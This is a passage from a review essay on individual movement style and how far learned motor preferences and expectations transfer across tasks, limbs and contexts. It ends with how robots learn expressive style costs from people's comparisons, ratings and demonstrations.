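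Experiments comparing the same person's movements under different conditions support part of this theory. *Movement Vigor as a Reflection of Subjective Economic Utility* (Shadmehr, Reppert and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people reached faster toward a rewarded target or a favorite candy bar, and walked more slowly uphill or under a load. It also points out that when moving slowly earns more, a valuable goal should slow people down. A fast reach alone therefore doesn't prove that the person wants the object badly.

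In *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement*, Berret, Castanier and colleagues (2018) asked 38 people to point at targets at a comfortable pace, with the arm straight and turning only at the shoulder. The turns ranged from 5 to 95 degrees. On average, a movement took 0.63 seconds plus 0.008 seconds per degree, so turning 60 degrees further took about half a second longer. They defined vigor by the extra time per degree, so a person who needed only 0.004 seconds per degree would be twice as vigorous as average. Some people were two to four times as vigorous as others. Differences between people accounted for 72 percent of the variance in vigor, differences between sessions for 11 percent, and differences between blocks of trials within a session for 17 percent.

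They then inferred a cost of time for each person. Their model assumes that people choose the duration T that minimizes

total cost = effort(T) + G(T)

where G is the cost of time. Taking longer reduces effort but raises G. At the best duration the two effects balance, so the slope of G must equal the rate at which effort is falling. The researchers calculated that rate from a model of the arm, which gave them the slope of G at one duration. Repeating this for the ten distances gave ten points on the slope, from which they reconstructed the curve.

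A simplified version shows that modest differences in pace can imply very large differences in how much time matters to people. If effort is the squared turning force at the shoulder, added up over the movement, and friction is negligible, then effort is proportional to A²/T³ for a turn of size A that takes time T. If each second also adds a fixed penalty g, the best duration is proportional to the square root of A divided by the fourth root of g. For someone to make the same turn in half the time, g would have to be 16 times as high.

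The curves that Berret and colleagues recovered were S-shaped, with the penalty for time rising slowly at first, fastest around 1.2 seconds, and more slowly after that. Their upper limit varied hugely between people (mean 43.7, standard deviation 71.2). It accounted for 89 percent of the variation in vigor, but that isn't evidence for the theory, because the researchers had calculated the curves from the same movements. A questionnaire provided an independent check. People who said they were easily bored had steeper curves, and boredom proneness explained 24 percent of the variation in steepness and 11 percent of the variation in vigor. Impulsivity had no significant effect, though the theory might lead one to expect it to.

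Berret and colleagues caution that G includes anything that grows with time, whether or not it comes from impatience. For instance, holding an arm up is tiring, and a slow movement requires attention for longer. These effects differ from task to task, so a curve inferred from someone's pointing may not be right for their walking, even if they are equally impatient in both.

Eye movements pose a further difficulty for the idea that differences in valuation explain why some people are more vigorous than others. According to Shadmehr and colleagues, the prospect of reward speeds up saccades as well as reaches, so on this account people who move their arms vigorously should also move their eyes vigorously. Value may change eye speed only a little, with most of the difference in eye speed between people coming from the eye muscles and the circuits that drive them. Or people may differ mainly in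 how they weigh effort, which matters less for moving an eye than for moving an arm. Neither explanation has been established.

### Good at one task, average at the next

Pace is only one aspect of movement. Kasuga, Heming and colleagues (2022), in *High intra-task and low inter-task correlations of motor skills in humans*, looked at many more, using a robotic frame that recorded the arms of 25 young adults. In the five tasks, people

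- reached quickly and accurately for targets 10 centimeters away
- hit approaching balls with virtual paddles
- carried a virtual ball on a bar held between both hands
- moved a fingertip back and forth between two targets as fast as they could
- kept a fingertip on a moving target.

This produced 76 measures, which form 2,850 possible pairs. Between 16 and 53 percent of the pairs within a task correlated significantly, depending on the task, compared with only 2.7 to 4.4 percent of the pairs across tasks. For example, someone who hit many balls might be good or bad at following a moving target.

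The figure is low partly because the threshold for significance was strict. With so many pairs tested on 25 people, a correlation had to reach 0.53 to count as significant, so the correlation of 0.41 between the two kinds of saccade would have fallen short. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with more than a weak general ability. If every pair of measures from different tasks had a true correlation of 0.4, about a fifth of the pairs should have reached the threshold. Only 3 or 4 percent would reach it if the true correlation were about 0.2 for every pair, or if a few pairs were strongly correlated and many others were uncorrelated.

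Kasuga and colleagues did find one measure, maximum speed, that tended to correlate across reaching, carrying the ball and moving back and forth. This fits the work on vigor, but participants in these tasks were told to be quick. Maximum speed under such instructions depends partly on what the arm can do, while vigor at a comfortable pace depends more on what the person chooses.

Most of the other measures are also a poor guide to style, because they record skill. The number of balls hit and the distance from a moving target measure how well someone did the task, not how they prefer to move. A minority of the measures are closer to style, such as which hand a person favors for hitting balls when either would do. The study is therefore strong evidence that skill at one arm task is a poor predictor of skill at another, and weaker evidence about whether preferences carry over.

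It also reports that, for the three tasks people did with each arm separately, left-arm measures correlated with right-arm measures about as strongly as measures from the same arm correlated with each other. Changing the task, by contrast, removed most of the correlation.

### Recognizable without a single setting

In Kasuga and colleagues' study, 25 people did all five tasks twice, which gave 50 sets of results. When a computer grouped the sets by similarity, 16 people's two sets landed next to each other, although each set had 49 possible neighbors. Three more pairs were nearly adjacent. Both rounds took place in the same session, so some of the resemblance may come from tiredness or mood that day.

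So people can be recognizable even if their scores in one task hardly predict their scores in another. In fact, independence between tasks makes people easier to tell apart. Suppose each of five tasks sorts people only into "high" and "low". If one setting governed all five, everyone would be either high in everything or low in everything. Independent tasks would allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, enough to give each of 25 people a different one. The fact that a computer can identify someone from a stable combination of habits is therefore not evidence of a general style.

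The same caution applies to most of the movement signatures in Vidal and Lacquaniti's review, because each comes from one kind of task. Nobody used a person's walk to identify their throw, for example. Two studies of walking, each with more than 100 people, identified the walker more than 99 percent of the time from the forces under the feet. In a throwing study, a single throw was enough to identify the thrower. In a catching study, six people caught balls about equally well but moved their arms in very different ways, and these differences were still present a year later, which is good evidence of style in particular.

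People are also worse than computers at spotting such signatures. Coste, Bardy and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding identity from motion*, filmed 15 people improvising swaying movements and later showed them the recordings as moving dots. Given one clip of themselves and one of somebody else, the average participant would have rated their own as more likely to be theirs 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best participant reached 94 percent and the worst 53. Participants tended to mistake other people's movements for their own when the two looked similar.

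Handwriting is the best-known example of a style that persists when a person uses a different body part. Vidal and Lacquaniti report that the shape of a person's signature tends to stay the same when the person writes it larger or faster, or with the other hand, a foot or the mouth. These body parts use different muscles and joints, so the writer cannot be repeating a learned pattern of muscle commands. Something more abstract must carry over, such as the shape and order of the strokes. Most people write badly with a foot, so the example also shows that style can persist without skill.

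However, the task is still to write the same name. Handwriting is therefore a similar case to Kasuga and colleagues' study of the left and right arms, where the effector changed but the task did not. It gives no reason to expect that someone with large, rounded letters will also walk with large, rounded movements.

Some differences between people seem to lie in what they are trying to achieve. Vidal and Lacquaniti describe work by Hilt and colleagues, who explained individual ways of reaching with the whole body by modeling each person as minimizing a different mixture of energy, joint smoothness and turning force. A person could in principle carry such a mixture, unlike a habit of bending the knees, into another task. Besides vigor, the review identifies a second candidate for a general trait, which is how much people vary from one attempt to the next when they learn a new movement. These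 differences between people are consistent across movements and body parts.

### The same person in a different setting

Even within one task, a personal style may depend on circumstances. Resistance to movement appears not to change how fast people move relative to one another. *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* reports that people's vigor scores were correlated across three levels of effort, with and without a motor resisting their movements. When an elastic coupling joined two people, however, their movements took less time, and the slower partner's vigor had a disproportionate influence on the pair.

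Fear is a more drastic change. In *Heterogeneities of the perceptual-motor style during locomotion at height*, Wang, Bargiotas and colleagues (2024) had 16 people with no fear of heights walk along a virtual street, then a virtual plank 20 centimeters wide at the height of the 30th floor, and then the street again. The researchers measured posture, steps, jerk and the exponent of the speed–curvature power law, among other things. They expected the plank to change how people walked, but were surprised by how much the changes differed from person to person. About two thirds changed the duration of their steps, and a third changed the length of their steps. Many tilted their heads forward, while changes in the arms and trunk varied in direction.

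The plank adds a danger that was absent on the street. Two people who weigh effort and time the same way may weigh the danger of falling differently, and their walking on the street would not show this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that fear, reliance on vision and attention to one's own balance all contributed, but they did not measure these.

Afterward, 87 percent of participants also walked on the street with a different step length and width. The height may have had a lasting effect, or people may have become used to the headset. It is unclear which, because no comparison group walked on the street three times. Some of the percentages are also unreliable. For example, 52 percent of participants reportedly changed their head posture, but 52 percent of 16 is not a whole number.

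People can keep a personal style even when everyone's walk changes. If everyone took shorter steps on the plank, but those with the longest steps on the street still had the longest, personal style would have survived. Wang and colleagues compared each person's walk between conditions but did not test whether people kept their rank. Because people responded differently, the same adjustment for everyone probably would not predict a person's walk on the plank from their walk on the street.

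### How much is shared

| What changes | What people share across it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right arm, same task | Vigor; most measures of performance | High for vigor (Labaune and colleagues); as strong as within one arm for performance (Kasuga and colleagues) |
| Hand to foot or mouth, same signature | Shape of the writing | Easily recognizable (Vidal and Lacquaniti) |
| Head to arm | Vigor | Tight link (Reppert and colleagues) |
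| Reaching to walking | Vigor | Significant, but weaker than between the arms (Labaune and colleagues) |
| Limbs to eyes | Little or no vigor | Weak or absent (Reppert and colleagues; Labaune and colleagues) |
| One arm task to another | Maximum speed, and little else | 2.7 to 4.4 percent of pairs, averaging 0.59 where significant (Kasuga and colleagues) |

Vigor is the best candidate for a personal setting that carries over to new kinds of task, at least for movements of the head and limbs. But a correlation between tasks shows only that people keep roughly the same rank. To show that people reuse the same setting unchanged, researchers would have to estimate a person's cost of time from reaching, combine it with a model of the effort of walking, and predict that person's walking speed before seeing them walk.

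## When do people share what they learned between tasks, and when do they keep it separate?

Vigor seems to carry over between the limbs, but it is hard to tell where a person's vigor came from. Researchers have more control when they teach people something new, such as how long a light usually stays on or how hard to push against a sideways force, and then change the situation. People may apply what they learned, or they may start over. Which is better depends on how similar the two situations are. The same problem arises for a learned style of behavior whenever the task changes.

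### Combining an expectation with evidence

Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe a cat that runs into the garden to escape a bath. The owner hears a meow and also knows where the cat tends to hide. Suppose the meow seems to come from 10 meters along a hedge, but the cat usually hides around the 4-meter mark. A Bayesian estimate lies between the two:

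estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expectation

The weight w depends on precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

w = precision of evidence / (precision of evidence + precision of expectation)

If the owner's hearing is typically off by 3 meters, its precision is 1/9 ≈ 0.11. If the cat's hiding places typically vary by 1.5 meters, the precision of the expectation is 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44. The meow then gets a weight of 0.2, and the owner should look 5.2 meters along the hedge. On a windy day, when hearing is off by 6 meters, the weight falls to about 0.06 and the owner should look 4.4 meters along. The owner can work this out without having searched for the cat in the wind before.

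### One merged expectation or two

When two sets of durations differ, people would do best to learn a separate expectation for each. Roach, McGraw and colleagues (2017) tested whether they do in *Generalisation of prior information for rapid Bayesian time estimation*. Participants saw a patch of light and then held down a key for what felt like the same duration. One set of durations centered on 0.32 seconds and the other on 1.28 seconds. When people saw only one set in a block of trials, they held the key too long for the shortest durations in the set and not long enough for the longest, as the formula predicts if they had learned roughly what to expect.

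When the two sets alternated within a session, people's answers shifted toward a single duration between the sets, mainly because they held the key longer for the short lights. This happened even when short lights always appeared on one side of the screen and long lights on the other, and when the short stimuli were lights and the long ones were tones. People could easily tell the sets apart, but they still formed one merged expectation, which split only gradually over eight sessions of 140 trials each.

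People separated the two sets of durations much faster when each set required a different response. In one experiment, they held a key to reproduce one set and said a drawn-out "ba" to reproduce the other. Their answers showed no sign of merging within a single session, although the lights followed the same sequence as before. The sets also did not merge when people only watched one of them, or judged whether each of its durations was longer or shorter than average. Each of these comparisons involved only nine people, so a small amount of merging could have gone unnoticed.

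Later experiments tested how different the responses have to be for people to keep what they learned separate. In *Body-part specificity for learning of multiple prior distributions in human coincidence timing*, Matsumura, Roach and colleagues (2024) showed people three flashes at equal intervals and asked them to press a key exactly when the third appeared. The intervals averaged 0.7 seconds in one set and 1.4 seconds in the other. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's responses to each set and compared the two curves at an interval midway between the sets, where the curves should agree if the person has only one expectation.

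People who used one finger for both sets still had a merged expectation after 640 trials. Those who used the index finger for one set and the middle finger for the other separated their expectations after the first 160 trials, and those who used different hands did so within the first 160.

But a tennis player can't change hands for every fast ball, so Natsume, Roach and Miyazaki (2025), in *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple prior distributions*, had everyone press the key with the same hand throughout. For one of the sets, half the participants also pressed a second key with the other hand in one experiment and said "ba" in another. Tanaka, Takaki and colleagues (2026), in *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple timing priors*, repeated the test with an extra press of the other hand or of a foot, and used the color of the flashes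 to distinguish the sets. In all four cases, the extra movement made the two expectations differ more than they did in a comparison group that made no extra movement.

| Responses to the two sets | People making them | When the expectations separated | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger for both | 8 | Not within 640 trials | Matsumura and colleagues |
| Index finger for one, middle finger for the other | 8 | After the first 160 trials | Matsumura and colleagues |
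| Left hand for one, right hand for the other | 8 | Within the first 160 trials | Matsumura and colleagues |
| Same hand for both, other hand added for one | 16 | Further than the comparison group within the first 320 trials | Natsume and colleagues |
| Same hand for both, "ba" added for one | 16 | Further than the comparison group in trials 321–640 | Natsume and colleagues |
| Same hand for both, other hand added for one | 20 | Further than the comparison group in trials 321–640 | Tanaka and colleagues |
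| Same hand for both, foot added for one | 20 | Further than the comparison group in trials 321–640 | Tanaka and colleagues |

The comparison groups in the 2025 and 2026 studies also separated the sets slightly, even though they made the same response to both. Natsume and colleagues suggest that their displays made the sets unusually easy to tell apart, for example by showing one set on one side of the screen and the other on both sides at once. Visual differences therefore also seem to affect how much people separate the sets, but less than differences in response do.

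People can also keep what they learned only partly separate. In the first 160 trials with two hands, people's expectation for the short set centered on 1.16 seconds, longer than any interval in that set. They had begun to distinguish the sets, but the long one still strongly influenced their responses to the short one. *Supramodal representation of temporal priors calibrates interval timing* (2017) reports a similar result for intervals that people saw or heard. The expectation that best described their behavior was a weighted average of the two sets, with weights that differed from person to person.

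### Using an old expectation with new evidence

Someone who has learned an expectation should also be able to use it when the evidence becomes less reliable, as the cat's owner does in the wind. Kiryakova and colleagues tested this with a game in which 26 people guessed where an octopus was hidden along a horizontal line. Eight dots scattered around the octopus gave a clue to its position. White octopuses tended to be on one side of the screen and black ones on the other, and the positions of one color varied much less. People saw the true position after every guess, so they could learn these patterns.

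For the first 900 trials, the dots were either tightly clustered or moderately spread out. People could have done well by memorizing how much to trust the dots for each combination of color and spread, without any general rule for weighing evidence. The researchers then introduced dots scattered twice as widely as the moderate ones. Memorized weights would not cover these, but someone who follows the Bayesian rule should immediately rely on them less. For the octopus that moved around more, the ideal weight on the dots falls from about 0.85 at the moderate spread to 0.58 at the new one.

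People relied on the new dots slightly less than on the moderate ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.103). In a second experiment, the researchers told 12 new participants that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved quite a bit. The difference was then significant (p = 0.034), and a direct comparison of the two experiments confirmed that the hint had helped. Both groups still relied on the scattered dots far more than they should have.

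People in these two experiments had learned where to expect the octopuses. On trials without dots, their guesses varied about as much as the octopuses' true positions did. But when dots were present, they gave that expectation too little weight. Novelty can't fully explain this, because they also relied too much on the moderately spread dots, which they had seen from the start. In a third experiment, all three kinds of dots appeared from the beginning, and people's weighting was still not ideal. However, their guesses without dots suggest that they had not properly learned the habits of the octopus that stayed closer to its usual place. Kiryakova and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people did reweight immediately, but those people had to learn only one expectation at a time.

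### Knowledge that stays with one movement

Keeping two sets of durations apart is sensible because they really do differ. People also keep things apart when sharing would help.

Feulner, Postin and colleagues (2021), in *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning*, asked people to find a hidden treasure on a ring. On each of 20 trials, a line appeared near the treasure, and people could estimate the treasure's position by averaging the lines they had seen. For ten trials they answered by looking at their best guess, and for the other ten by looking at the point directly opposite it. The treasure stayed in the same place, so at the switch they only had to turn their answer halfway round the ring.

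Guesses improved over the first ten trials at about the same rate with either kind of eye movement. After the switch, accuracy and confidence fell almost to where they had started, and the first new guess was unrelated to the guesses before it. Twenty more people did the task after being told more clearly that the treasure would not move. Most reported knowing this, but their performance dropped in the same way.

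The researchers argue that people mainly remember where they looked rather than the lines they saw. In the first ten trials, a person's earlier guesses predicted their next guess better than the earlier lines did. A memory of looking left is little help to someone who now has to look right, even if they know that the treasure is still on the left.

Learned forces can be just as specific. In *Learned Manipulation at Unconstrained Contacts Does Not Transfer across Hands* (Fu, Choi and colleagues, 2014), people lifted an object shaped like an upside-down T, with a 400-gram weight hidden on one side of its base. To keep it level, they had to apply a turning force of 255 newton-millimeters from the moment it left the table. With the right hand, they learned to supply about 60 percent of this within four lifts. After eight lifts they made a single lift under changed conditions, and they repeated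 this cycle four times.

One group of 12 made the changed lift with the left hand. On their first attempt they applied only 27 newton-millimeters, about as little as on their first lift with the right hand, and they then improved no faster than people who had never practiced with the right hand. Another group kept using the right hand but turned the object around, so that the weight was on the other side. They first applied 60 newton-millimeters in the wrong direction, and by the fourth changed lift they applied only 39 in the correct direction. The old habit persisted even though they had turned the object themselves and so knew that the weight had moved. The left hand had no such habit to overcome. A third group, which changed hands and also turned the object, did as well as people who had never practiced with the right hand.

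Simpler knowledge does pass between the hands. Fu and colleagues cite studies in which people learned how heavy or slippery an object was with one hand, then gripped it with the correct force using the other. Gripping harder is the same adjustment for either hand. But tilting an object clockwise requires opposite forearm rotations for the two hands, so people can't simply repeat with the left hand the rotation they learned with the right.

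### How far a learned correction spreads

Reaching movements allow finer tests of how far learning generalizes. Researchers can have a robotic handle push the hand sideways in proportion to its speed (a "force field"), or they can display the hand's position in the wrong place. People learn to compensate for both.

When people learn to compensate for a force field, only part of that learning carries over to other conditions. In an experiment that Tanaka and colleagues describe, people learned to compensate with one arm, but much of the learning did not carry over when the same arm made the same reach while the other arm also moved. Adding a foot movement had no such effect, although it did help people separate two expectations about time. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that reaches need to stay the same whatever the legs are doing, while timing often involves coordinating the whole body. Fu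 and colleagues cite studies of reaching in which practice with one arm helped the other when the force had the same direction and hindered it when the direction was reversed. In lifting, practice with one hand neither helped nor hindered the other.

Displaced visual feedback raises another problem, because people can't tell from a single reach what has changed. Suppose someone reaches 10 centimeters straight ahead, and the cursor that represents the hand appears 3 centimeters too far to the left. If the whole display has been rotated, a reach to the right will appear too far forward, but if it has been skewed sideways, that reach will appear where it should. How people adjust a reach to the right therefore shows which change they assume.

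Turnham, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Inferring Visuomotor Priors for Sensorimotor Learning*, measured what people assume about distortions of visual feedback. In each of three sessions, eight people experienced about 150 different distortions, with normal feedback in between. In the first session, the distortions had little pattern, but people tended to interpret them as rotations. In the later sessions, the researchers made the distortions as unlike rotations as possible, and the preference for rotations disappeared. People had learned something about how distortions vary, as well as how to correct each one.

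In this experiment, people also adjusted their second reach about as much whether the new target lay in the same direction as the first or a different one. However, all the targets were in one rectangular area near the starting point, and people saw the cursor only at the end of each reach. A correction that someone practices hundreds of times toward a single target might carry over less to other targets.

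### Inferring which memory applies

In daily life, situations usually change without any announcement. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that people constantly estimate which familiar situation they are in, and that this estimate controls both what they do and what they learn.

Suppose, for example, that a person lifting a milk carton has one memory for full cartons, which need 10 newtons of force, and another for nearly empty ones, which need 2. If the carton looks as if it has a 75 percent chance of being full, the model averages the memories and predicts a force of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 newtons. The carton then flies upward, which makes it much more likely that it was nearly empty. The model updates each memory in proportion to its new probability, so the memory for empty cartons changes a lot and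 the memory for full ones hardly at all. If neither memory explains what happened, the model creates a new one.

Behavior can therefore change because a memory changes or because a person becomes more confident that a different memory applies. Heald and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these two causes. Eight people learned to resist a sideways force while reaching, then briefly experienced the opposite force, which brought their behavior almost back to normal. A virtual channel then kept the hand on a straight line, which prevented errors while the researchers measured how hard people pushed.

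Early in this last phase, the researchers reintroduced the original force for two reaches. People began to push strongly against it again and were still doing so when the experiment ended. This fits the idea that people used the two reaches to work out which old memory to use. Under an older model, with a fast and a slow learning process but no separate situations, the extra pushing should have faded quickly. The new model fitted the data better for six of the eight people.

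In a further experiment, 24 people learned that one target location went with a push to the left and another with a push to the right. The researchers then sometimes paired a location with the wrong push for a single reach, and measured how much the memory for one of the two pairings changed. It changed most when location and push both matched that pairing, least when both matched the other, and by an intermediate amount when only one matched. People thus seem to spread what they learn over several memories according to how likely each is to apply.

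The model can also explain the timing experiments if people treat a change of response as strong evidence of a new situation, and a change of color or position as weak evidence. Roach and colleagues similarly suggest that the brain may sort experiences into clusters and split a cluster in two only when there is enough evidence for both. But the model doesn't require responses to be better evidence than colors, so that difference has to come from experience or from the way the brain is organized. The treasure experiment is harder to explain this way, since people knew that the treasure had not moved and still couldn't use what they had learned.

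### How much should a learner share?

A merged expectation and a completely separate one are the two ends of a range, and statistics offers a rule for choosing a point in between. Suppose every task has its own best setting, such as the best speed for carrying a cup or opening a door. These settings vary around a common mean μ with variance τ² (tau squared), so a small τ² means that the tasks are alike. In a new task, the learner makes n observations, each with noise variance σ² (sigma squared). The best estimate of the new setting is

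estimate = w × (average of the new observations) + (1 − w) × μ

w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

This is the cat owner's rule, with the common mean as the expectation and the new task's data as the evidence. Take σ² = 4 and n = 4, so that n/σ² = 1. If τ² = 1, then w = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the learner should weight the new data and the common mean equally. If τ² = 0.1, then w = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09, and the learner should give the common mean a weight of about 0.91. With a common mean of 8 and new observations that average 10, the estimate is 9 when τ² = 1 and about 8.2 when τ² = 0.1.

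The new task's own data should get more weight as they accumulate, but at τ² = 0.1 the learner needs 40 observations before they should get half the weight. Separating the tasks slowly can therefore be reasonable for someone who has good grounds to think they are alike.

The table shows the average squared error that results from three policies when n = 4 and σ² = 4.

| τ² | w | Use only the common mean | Use only the new data | Combine them with weight w |
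|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |

Combining is always best, but it requires the learner to know τ², the variance in settings between tasks. A learner who has seen only one task can't estimate τ², because one task supplies only one setting. Practicing that task a thousand times would determine its setting very precisely but wouldn't show whether the next task's setting is close to it. The learner doesn't know the common mean either, and can only use the old task's setting in its place. Since both tasks vary around the mean, the difference between their settings has variance 2τ². Even a learner who knew that τ² = 1 should therefore give the new data a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

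A learner in this position has to guess τ², and some wrong guesses lead to much larger errors than others. Suppose the learner knows the common mean but assumes that τ² = 0.1 when it is really 10. The error is then about 8.3, eight times as large as if the learner had ignored the old tasks. Assuming 10 when the truth is 0.1 gives an error of 0.83, which is far from the best possible result of 0.09 but still slightly better than using the new data alone. Sharing too little can waste what the learner already knows, but it can't do worse than starting afresh. The harm from sharing too much grows with the difference between the tasks.

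People tend to merge tasks they handle with the same movement and separate tasks they handle with different ones, which may be a guess of this kind. It worked badly with the treasure, where the right answer was the same for both eye movements, and with the rotated object, where the same hand needed the opposite force. A second task gives the learner only one difference from which to estimate τ². People in Turnham and colleagues' experiment met about 150 distortions in a session, which gave them a much better basis for learning how much one case reveals about the next.

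## How well does a style learned from people's comparisons carry over in robots?

Engineers who teach a robot a style usually give it little variety to learn from, often only a few dozen judgments about movements that serve similar purposes. Whether the style works for new tasks then depends heavily on the assumptions the engineers build in.

In 2018, Zhou and Dragan first clearly described the idea of learning a style cost once from people's comparisons, then adding it to the cost of each new task. Animators had already learned costs for walking styles from demonstrations, but it is hard to demonstrate sadness with a robot arm, so Zhou and Dragan used comparisons instead. Newer methods have since replaced theirs. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes systems such as GenEM, in which the language model GPT-4 translates a written request for an expressive behavior into robot movements. The 2018 experiment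 is still useful because it is simple enough to show what carried over and why.

### Three styles for a robot arm

Zhou and Dragan wanted a robot arm to look happy, sad or hesitant while doing ordinary work. They represented each movement as ten arm positions equally spaced in time. The task cost was the sum of the squared differences between successive positions, which favors short, even movements. Planning software searched for the movement with the lowest total cost.

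To learn the style cost, the software took the best movement under its current estimate and added small, smooth bends to create variants for a person to compare. Without the bends, the two movements in each pair would have been nearly identical, and the person's choice would have given little information about the style. Zhou and Dragan collected 16 comparisons each for happy and sad, and 15 for hesitant.

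They tried two forms of style cost. The first was a weighted sum of features that they designed by hand. They had recorded an actress doing everyday tasks in different styles, and noticed that she dipped her head and kept her arms close to her body when she acted sad. A robot arm has no head, so they measured the hand at the end of the arm instead. The comparisons then determined the weights:

| Feature, averaged over the movement | Weight for happy | Weight for sad |
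|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance of the hand from the base | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Height of the hand | −0.79 | 0.42 |
| Angle between the hand's direction and straight up | 0.38 | −0.50 |

The planner minimizes the cost, so a negative weight rewards a feature. The happy arm moves high and avoids pointing its hand downward, while the sad arm stays low and close to its base with its hand pointing down. Zhou and Dragan had also expected the happy arm to reach outward, but the weight for that feature was close to zero.

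For hesitant, they added nine features for speed, one for each step between successive positions. This meant fitting 12 weights to 15 comparisons.

The second form of style cost was a small neural network, so nobody had to decide in advance that height or drooping mattered. For each step of the movement, the network took in the arm's current and previous positions and the step's number, and produced 21 numbers. The style cost was the sum of the squares of these numbers over the whole movement.

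For the hesitant style, the hand-designed cost made the arm start quickly and slow down near the goal, while the network made it start slowly and then speed up. People rated both as more hesitant than the neutral movement, though they preferred the network's version when they had to choose. Fifteen comparisons evidently did not determine which half of a hesitant movement should be slow.

### New positions, but not a new kind of task

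Zhou and Dragan tested the costs on carrying, placing and handing over an object, with start and goal positions not used in training. Sixty people, 20 for each task, rated how happy, sad and hesitant the movements looked. In a second study, 30 people ranked the movements from most to least expressive of each style.

Both learned costs clearly beat the neutral movement in both studies, but there was no conclusive difference between the two costs. The effect varied somewhat with the task (p = 0.05), and people identified the styles more easily in handover tasks than in carrying tasks.

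The network needed extra help to generalize to new positions. If a person judges that a low, drooping movement to the robot's left looks sad, the same movement to the right should look equally sad, because it differs only by a rotation about the vertical axis. This rotation doesn't change the hand's height, tilt or distance from the base, so the hand-designed cost is the same for both movements. But the network received the arm's actual position, which does change. With so few comparisons, it tended to overfit to particular start and goal pairs, linking sadness to movement toward a certain spot.

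Zhou and Dragan therefore made many copies of each comparison. In every copy, they rotated both movements by the same random angle and kept the person's answer. This trained the network to ignore direction, but the designers had assumed that direction was irrelevant; they hadn't learned it from the judges' answers. Rotation about the vertical axis also covers only one kind of novelty, and doesn't help with a higher shelf, for example.

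For the planner, carrying, placing and handing over are one task with different endpoints, since success always means getting from start to goal without a collision. The study therefore shows that a style cost can work unchanged on new instances of a task, but not that it can work on a new kind of task.

The difference matters for opening a fridge, which Zhou and Dragan mention as a goal. While the robot holds the handle, the hinge fixes the hand's path and most of its tilt. The sad cost is then almost the same for every way of opening the door, so it has almost no effect on the motion. The hand-designed sad cost also has no feature for speed, so it can't make the robot open the door slowly, as a person might expect a sad robot to do. The hesitant cost does have a feature for speed, but with one weight for each of nine numbered steps. If a longer task needed 20 positions, someone would have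 to decide how to spread the nine weights over 19 steps.

### One map for many emotions

Using a separate cost function for each style also makes new styles laborious to add, because comparisons about sadness don't help with anger. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a dataset of hesitant robot movements taught by dancers, calls this approach inefficient and says it generalizes poorly across emotions.

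Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion*, replaced the separate costs with a single map. Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how energetic) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). On scales from −1 to 1, joy lies near (1, 1, 1), sadness near (−1, −1, −1) and fear near (−1, 1, −1). Sripathy and colleagues trained a neural network f to predict where people would place a movement ξ (xi) in this space. For a target emotion e,

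style cost = ‖f(ξ) − e‖²

which is the squared distance between the emotion that the movement conveys and the intended one.

Suppose the network places a movement at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The style cost is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 if the target is joy, 4.75 if it is fear and 6.75 if it is sadness. One judgment therefore gives information about all three emotions, and about others not yet requested. People gave three numbers for each movement, so the judgments were ratings rather than comparisons.

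In tests with simulated judges, the map needed fewer ratings to learn a set of emotions than separate cost functions did, and its advantage grew as the number of emotions rose from two to six. Twelve people then taught a simulated vacuum robot by rating 40 movements each, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Afterward, the robot performed movements meant to express six emotions, on three randomly chosen tasks for each. People recognized each intended emotion significantly more often than chance. They were more consistent at distinguishing an emotion from its opposite than at picking it out of all six.

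This is good evidence of transfer to new emotions. However, each person judged a robot trained on their own ratings, and different participants' robots expressed anger in quite different ways, so a stranger might find the emotions harder to recognize. As for new tasks, Sripathy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only locomotion, though with different starts, goals and obstacles, and leave handling objects to future work.

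*PAMoR* (2026) applies the same idea but relies less on people's judgments. It uses fixed formulas to compute the valence and arousal of a humanoid robot's movement, and the robot largely keeps to the requested action when its emotion changes. Earlier research shows which features of movement raise valence or arousal, but not how much each should count, so *PAMoR* weights them equally and describes this as only a convention. Comparisons like those Zhou and Dragan collected could help set the weights.

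### From a practice assembly to the real one

Style can also include the order in which someone does things, such as whether they prefer to do the hard parts of a job first or last. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, tested whether a robot could learn a person's preference from a short practice assembly and use it to anticipate what they would do in a longer one. The robot learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

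Nineteen people assembled a simple practice model in 6 steps and a model airplane in 17. The researchers described each person's preferences with six weights. Two were for continuing with the same part or the same tool. The other four were for doing physically or mentally demanding actions early or late. For example, the reward for leaving physical effort until late was

weight × fraction of the task completed × physical effort of the action

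If an action has an effort of 6 and the weight is 1, doing it a tenth of the way through the task earns 0.6, and doing it nine tenths of the way through earns 5.4. Because the formula uses the fraction completed instead of the step number, the same weight works for a task of 6 steps or 17. The hesitant robot arm's nine numbered speed weights can't be applied across different lengths in this way.

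The researchers fitted the weights to each person's practice assembly and used them unchanged to predict the airplane assembly. They did use effort ratings from the new task, which participants gave after trying each action, but they fitted nothing to the order in which people built the airplane.

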